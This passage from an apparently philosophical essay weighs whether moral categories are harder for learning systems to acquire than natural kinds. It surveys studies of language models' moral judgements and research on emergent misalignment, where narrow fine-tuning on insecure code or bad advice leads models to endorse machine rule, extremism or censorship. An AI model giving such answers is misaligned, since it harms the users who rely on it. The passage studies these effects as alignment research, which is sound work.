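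Mucsányi and colleagues describe several more cases. Image networks that accurately recognise cats fail when someone changes the texture of the fur but keeps the outline, a change that hardly affects people's recognition. A network that has mostly seen keyboards next to monitors may still report a keyboard after someone erases it from the picture. In one study they cite, networks that could fit the data using any of four features relied on colour over size, size over shape and shape over orientation, whatever their design.

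Shape is a better guide to cats than texture, but a model will still rely on texture if shape is harder to learn and nearly every cat in the training set has fur. The advantage that the argument gives to natural kinds must therefore come from a smaller difference in description length between the intended category and its best proxy, or from more frequent training cases in which the two differ, and not from the category's being a natural kind.

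Such cases are usually easy to supply for natural kinds. A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on water to identify ducks can photograph ducks on a lawn, and nobody will dispute that they are ducks. She can also give rare examples extra weight. If one example in a thousand separates the categories, counting each of those examples twenty times reduces the crossover from about 26,000 examples to about 2,100. But only two of those 2,100 would be separating cases, so the learner's choice would depend heavily on two labels being right.

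Separating cases may be quite common in writing about norms, since people argue more about whether a killing was self-defence than about ordinary murders. A large collection of court reports could therefore separate "murder" from "killing" more often than a random sample of killings would. This counts against the argument, which tends to rest on the assumption that training examples are typical.

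People label disputed cases inconsistently. If half the labels agree with a simpler proxy in the cases where it differs from the intended category, collecting more such labels doesn't help the learner tell the two apart. A chemist can correct disputed labels for gold by testing the samples, but for fairness someone has to decide whose labels to count. Given enough data, the learner will adopt that decision.

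## Evaluative categories in language models

Language models train on a large share of what people have written about right and wrong, including disputed cases. If normative categories are as hard to learn as premise 2 implies, the models' moral judgements should be poor.

### Familiar cases and reworded ones

Language models' moral judgements are close to people's on familiar cases. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. But the scenarios came from published studies, so a model might do well just by recognising the kind of sentence that usually describes a bad act.

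*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewording 30 of the scenarios so that they looked much the same but meant something different. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
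|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongly convicted prisoners → rightly convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original items, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Part of this drop may be statistical, because people's average ratings of the reworded items were closer together, which tends to lower any correlation. But the models also changed their ratings too little. Rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur is a model tuned on about ten million human responses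 from psychology experiments.

GPT-4o-mini seems to have used a proxy category, such as "worded like a cruel act". It probably didn't just take "shave" for a misprint, since it was told that surprising words were not errors. All four models are far behind the best current ones and may have weaknesses that later models lack. Similar failures also occur outside morality. Schröder and colleagues cite a study in which models ignored the fact that a container was transparent when working out what somebody believed was inside. The experiment therefore shows that agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model has learned the right boundary, but it doesn't show that norms are harder to learn than kinds.

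A model can also agree with people about a verdict but differ about the grounds for it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models broadly matched people in judging the doctor's character better if he reported the fraud. But people didn't think that reporting showed a stronger wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards colleagues when he reported it. Every model rated the wish to help higher when the doctor reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

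In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less closely related to judgements of character than they were in people. If this reflects how the models judge character, they should be too lenient towards a doctor who reports fraud mainly to ruin a colleague. Wu and Dreher's data can't establish whether it does, because they are correlations between ratings given together.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models come close to human judgements of real dilemmas when people largely agree. When models and people explained their judgements, the ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions by models but only 35.2% by people. A rule based on a few values would be shorter than one based on many, and might still fit nearly all the cases on which people agree. But the explanations may not reflect what produced the judgements.

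As language models become more capable, their moral judgements can become steadier while fewer people share them. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), inducing an emotion reversed a model's ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim in up to 20% of cases, and more capable models were less susceptible. But in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that more capable models' moral priorities differed more from those of a representative human sample. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in dilemmas about self-driving cars, where larger models have the same preferences as people on average but express them almost without exception.

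### Knowing a category and acting on it

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, that models like GPT-4 had already undermined part of the older case for pessimism. He distinguished between a system understanding human values, people having a usable specification of those values, and a system being motivated by them. He claimed progress on the second, because anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He thought earlier writers, including Yudkowsky, had expected such a specification to be very hard to obtain.

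Yudkowsky and others replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected an advanced system to understand what people value, and that the difficulty was making the system pursue it. A system can predict exactly which outcomes people will call good and use this knowledge to pursue some other goal.

Barnett has a point about *Magical Categories*, which was partly about the boundary a machine would learn from labelled smiles. A designer today could ask a language model whether a galaxy of tiny smileys is a good outcome, and use the answer as a reward. The answer would almost certainly be no. Yudkowsky's 2008 example therefore no longer works against a designer who has such a model and uses its answers.

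But a specification that is good enough for conversation may be too inaccurate to serve as a goal. Suppose a model misjudges one outcome in a million, and another system searches a billion outcomes for those the model rates highest. The model will misjudge about a thousand of the billion, and the search will favour any that the model wrongly rates as excellent. The reworded scenarios suggest that real error rates can be much higher than one in a million, at least in older models.

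Both sides accept that a capable model will represent human values somehow, so neither argument depends on such categories having descriptions too long to learn. They disagree about what follows, and the disagreement concerns the same gap as the one between the clerk's knowledge of harm and her use of the word on her forms. To study this gap in a language model, researchers have to train the model further on ambiguous examples and see how it behaves in other cases.

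### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found such a case by accident. They trained a model that already behaved well on code with security holes. When they asked it unrelated questions, some of its answers endorsed rule by machines, extremist politics or contempt for women. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for this effect, in which training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area makes it give harmful answers about many other things.

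Turner and colleagues later got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. In most of these experiments, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values and for how coherent it is. An answer counts as emergent misalignment if it scores below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence, a cutoff that excludes gibberish. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

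The training examples don't determine how broad a rule the model learns. Thousands of bad answers to medical questions fit the rule "give bad answers" as well as they fit "give bad answers to medical questions". The size principle, which favoured narrow rules in the experiments on people, doesn't help here, because this kind of training typically penalises errors only in the answers, not in predicting the questions. The choice therefore depends on the model's own bias.

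### The cost of staying narrow

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why models end up with the broad rule. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow one. To do this, they added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the bad medical answers + λ × KL

Here KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new model and the original one on other topics. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's outputs with a code designed for the other's. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved much as before.

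They then compared the narrow solution with the broad one that ordinary training produces. The broad solution was more *efficient*, because it achieved a lower loss on the medical examples with a change of the same size to the model. It was also more *stable*, because random disturbances to that change reduced its performance less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the broad one. The direction in the model's internal representation that produced broad misalignment also influenced its predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow direction did. This suggests that the model acquired something like the broad category during pretraining because it helped to predict text.

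Efficiency and stability correspond to two parts of a description length. Suppose we describe the change to a pretrained model in a code that treats small changes as more likely than large ones, according to a bell curve of width σ. A change θ then takes about

|θ|² / (2σ² ln 2) + Σ log2(σ√(2π)/δ_i)

bits, where |θ| is the overall size of the change and δ_i is the precision needed for parameter i. An efficient solution makes the first term small, and a stable one makes the second small, since its parameters can be rougher.

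Suppose the first term is 100 bits for the broad solution. A narrow solution that needs a change 1.5 times as large takes 225 bits. If 30 of its parameters also need twice the precision, that adds 30 bits, making the narrow solution 155 bits longer in total. These numbers are invented, and ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise description length. But the measured differences are in the direction that, under the formula, gives the broad solution a shorter description.

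On this reading, the pretrained model needs fewer bits to specify the broad evaluative category than the narrow one, which is the reverse of what premise 2 suggests. The model already has some representation of "bad", and restricting it to medicine takes extra bits because it adds a condition.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a less harmful solution without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that behaved much better on other topics while fitting the financial examples equally well. This result would be expected if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but they tried only a few schedules on one data set.

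### Whether the economy is about badness

The result is weaker evidence about kinds and norms than it appears. The narrow rule, "bad and medical", adds a condition to the broad one, "bad", so it would usually be longer whatever "bad" meant, just as "red and square" takes more bits than "red". A fairer test would train a model on answers that fit both an evaluative rule and a descriptive one of similar breadth, such as "bad advice" and "advice to wait before doing anything".

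One experiment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread when nothing evaluative is involved. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built an artificial language whose prompts are sequences of steps. A prompt's *domain* determines the available steps, and its *task* determines what to answer. Every task has two acceptable kinds of answer, such as the last step or the first. They labelled one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned", but neither is better. After training on the "misaligned" answers in one domain, a small model also gave more of them in other domains.

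This could happen without the model having a concept of badness. The model may use the same computation for a task in every domain, so changing it for one domain changes it for the rest. Askin and colleagues found that the change spread more widely for tasks the model had learned well, which fits this explanation. Training a model on bad medical advice might lead it to give bad financial advice in the same way, because it presumably produces both by similar means. It is harder to explain how training on insecure code could lead to extremist politics without some representation that covers both.

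Forgetting could also contribute to broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. People had approved of the upvoted answers, so the models can't have learned from them that their answers should be bad. Further training probably weakened the effects of their earlier training in good behaviour. A badly behaved model may therefore have learned a rule of bad behaviour, lost some restraints, or both.

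### Changes of format and length

If a model has one simple representation of badness, it should use that representation for different kinds of bad examples. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues seemed to confirm this. They averaged a misaligned model's internal activity to find a direction associated with its bad answers, and found that models trained on different data sets had similar directions. Most of the cosine similarities were above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles.

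Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that those data sets all consisted of requests for advice. They repeated the comparison with other formats, including the same advice rewritten as computer code. One set contained no harmful advice, only unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Model family | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
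|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Changing the format while keeping the content cut the rate of broad misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

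These results are hard to reconcile with a single internal mechanism for badness. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a model represents badness simply, since it could have several ways of representing the same category. A direction found by averaging may also mix badness with features of the format. If so, two models could share the badness component but differ in the format component.

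Li and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how closely a question resembles the training questions. They measured how far each of 822 new questions lay from the training questions in the model's representation before any harmful training. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers from the trained model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For the three sets of harmful advice, open-ended questions also tended to be closer, and they leave more room for a harmful answer, so open-endedness could be an alternative explanation. It doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where open-endedness and distance weren't strongly related.

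Askin and colleagues found something similar with natural language. They trained models on harmful answers from one of twelve groups, each pairing a topic (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Harmful behaviour spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. A category like "bad answer" should cover bad summaries as well as bad advice, so these models seem to have learned a rule narrower than badness in general but broader than a single topic such as medicine.

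The length of training answers can also distort what a model learns and what researchers conclude from it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model on risky financial advice and on safe advice, which was much longer. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, and about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this. The model then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again. When they matched the lengths of the answers, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training could make the model misaligned again.

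Length was probably a proxy for safety. "Long" and "short" separated the two data sets almost as well as "safe" and "risky", and length is easy for a language model to represent. So even if a pretrained model can easily represent an evaluative category, it can still learn a simple descriptive one instead. Rao and colleagues studied one model and mainly one kind of advice. They also reproduced the original effect, so their results cast more doubt on claims about how quickly good behaviour returns than on the claim that narrow training can have broad effects.

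### How much pretraining matters

If broad misalignment is easy to learn because of what a model learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change how far the misalignment spreads. Askin and colleagues tested this in their artificial language by varying the share of "misaligned" answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, the rate at which misalignment spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest, it rose from about 7% to 15%. The pretraining data therefore had a limited effect, mostly on a task the model hadn't learned well. But the artificial answers have no moral content, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model had read less about cruelty.

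In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on real text, varying only what it said about AI systems. They then tested the models on questions that offered a good and a bad course of action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. Adding stories about badly behaved AI systems raised it to 51%, but had no effect on questions that matched none of the added stories.

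After training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Text about AI therefore affects how a model behaves initially, but seems to have little influence on whether the effects of narrow training spread. This is compatible with the efficiency result, because all four models had been trained on text about human cruelty, dishonesty and recklessness, and so could have had an efficient representation of bad behaviour. Removing that text too would be a more direct test, but would mean removing much of literature, history and the news.

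### Badness or a stock villain

The broad category might be a stock character, the villain. Many villains in novels, films and comics are cruel, crave power and despise the weak, so the concept of "what a villain would say" helps predict text. Like the concept of an orc, it compresses fiction well. Answers that recommend censorship or praise tyrants sound much more like a stock villain than like ordinary wrongdoers, most of whom are careless, petty or well-meaning.

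Much bad behaviour, such as forgetting to visit a sick friend, is not villainous. A model that had learned "bad" should give advice that is bad in this ordinary way as readily as it gives dramatically bad advice, whereas a model that had learned "villain" should favour the dramatic kind. The standard test questions can't distinguish the two well because several of them, such as the one about ruling the world, invite a dramatic answer.

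Some researchers have found internal features for "toxic" or "evil" characters that become more active after narrow harmful training, which supports the explanation that the model has started playing a villain. Li and colleagues compared such training with instructing a model to act evil. After the training, the harmfulness of an answer was strongly related to how closely the question resembled the training questions. The instruction made answers more harmful on average, but their harmfulness had no consistent relation to this resemblance. A model that had switched completely to playing a villain should presumably be villainous on every subject, so the result counts against a complete switch, though not a partial one.

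Rao and colleagues report another observation that fits neither explanation well. Their misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests. A villain would probably help with a crime, and helping would also count as "bad". Tice and colleagues found that removing most text about AI didn't prevent the effect, which makes it unlikely that the villain is the murderous computer of science fiction.

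Training a model on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause broad misalignment, even though such tastes are neither wicked nor villainous. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this training moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice. The shared category may instead be closer to "answers that people would dislike". That category is evaluative, since it depends on what people approve of, but it isn't moral badness. It resembles the pointers to common usage and raters' rewards. The experiments so far are better evidence that some category of this family is simple for the model to represent than that any particular one is.

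### Measuring the cost of kinds and norms in one model

Emergent misalignment gives only indirect evidence about description lengths. A more direct method is *probing*, in which researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise a concept from a large model's internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which simple linear probes could identify moral categories such as care and fairness, particularly from a model's middle layers. This shows that the information is available in a simple form. But a probe's accuracy alone is a poor measure of description length, because a probe trained on enough examples may learn a complicated rule of its own.

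Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020 to measure the number of bits needed to transmit the labels instead. The sender and the receiver both have the model's internal activity h_i for each example i, but only the sender has the labels y_i. The sender transmits the first block of n_1 yes-or-no labels at one bit each. Both parties train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. With m blocks, the total is

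L = n_1 + Σ_k Σ_i log2(1/p_k(y_i | h_i))

where k runs from 1 to m − 1, i runs over the examples in block k + 1, and p_k is the probability given by the probe trained on the first k blocks. As with the coloured digits, a quickly learned concept has a small total.

Suppose we send 1,000 labels in blocks of 10, 90 and 900, with the first block taking 1 bit per label. For "gold", the probe needs 0.5 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, so the total is 10 + 45 + 90 = 145 bits. For "harm", it needs 0.8 and 0.1, so the total is 10 + 72 + 90 = 172 bits. The two probes end up equally good, so comparing their final accuracy would not reveal the 27-bit difference.

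No published study appears to have used this method to compare kinds with norms in the same model. *From Tokens to Thoughts* compared models' groupings of ordinary nouns with people's, but did not compare kinds with norms. A suitable experiment could use, say, fifty natural kinds, fifty artefact kinds and fifty normative categories, each with short descriptions of cases that never name the category. Each set of descriptions would include cases that distinguish the category from its best proxy, such as gilded tungsten for gold and a sacking for harm.

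The most interesting quantity would be the length for the intended category minus the length for its proxy. If the argument is right, this difference will usually be larger for norms than for kinds. Repeating the measurement on a model with random parameters would show how much of each length depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

Disagreement among labellers would inflate the totals for norms. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe needs about 0.286 extra bits per label, or 286 bits for 1,000 labels, far more than the difference in the example. Using only cases on which everyone agrees would remove most of this noise, but a norm and its proxy are most likely to coincide in those cases. It would be better to collect many judgements of each case, estimate how much people disagree and subtract the bits that disagreement adds.

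A short code would show that a concept is easy to extract, but not that further training would lead the model to use it. Researchers should therefore also train the same model on labels that fit both the intended category and its proxy, then test it on cases where the two differ. Differences in description length might predict when the model learns the proxy instead of the category. If the model still learned the proxy more often for norms than for natural kinds with the same difference in length, something other than description length would have to explain that gap.
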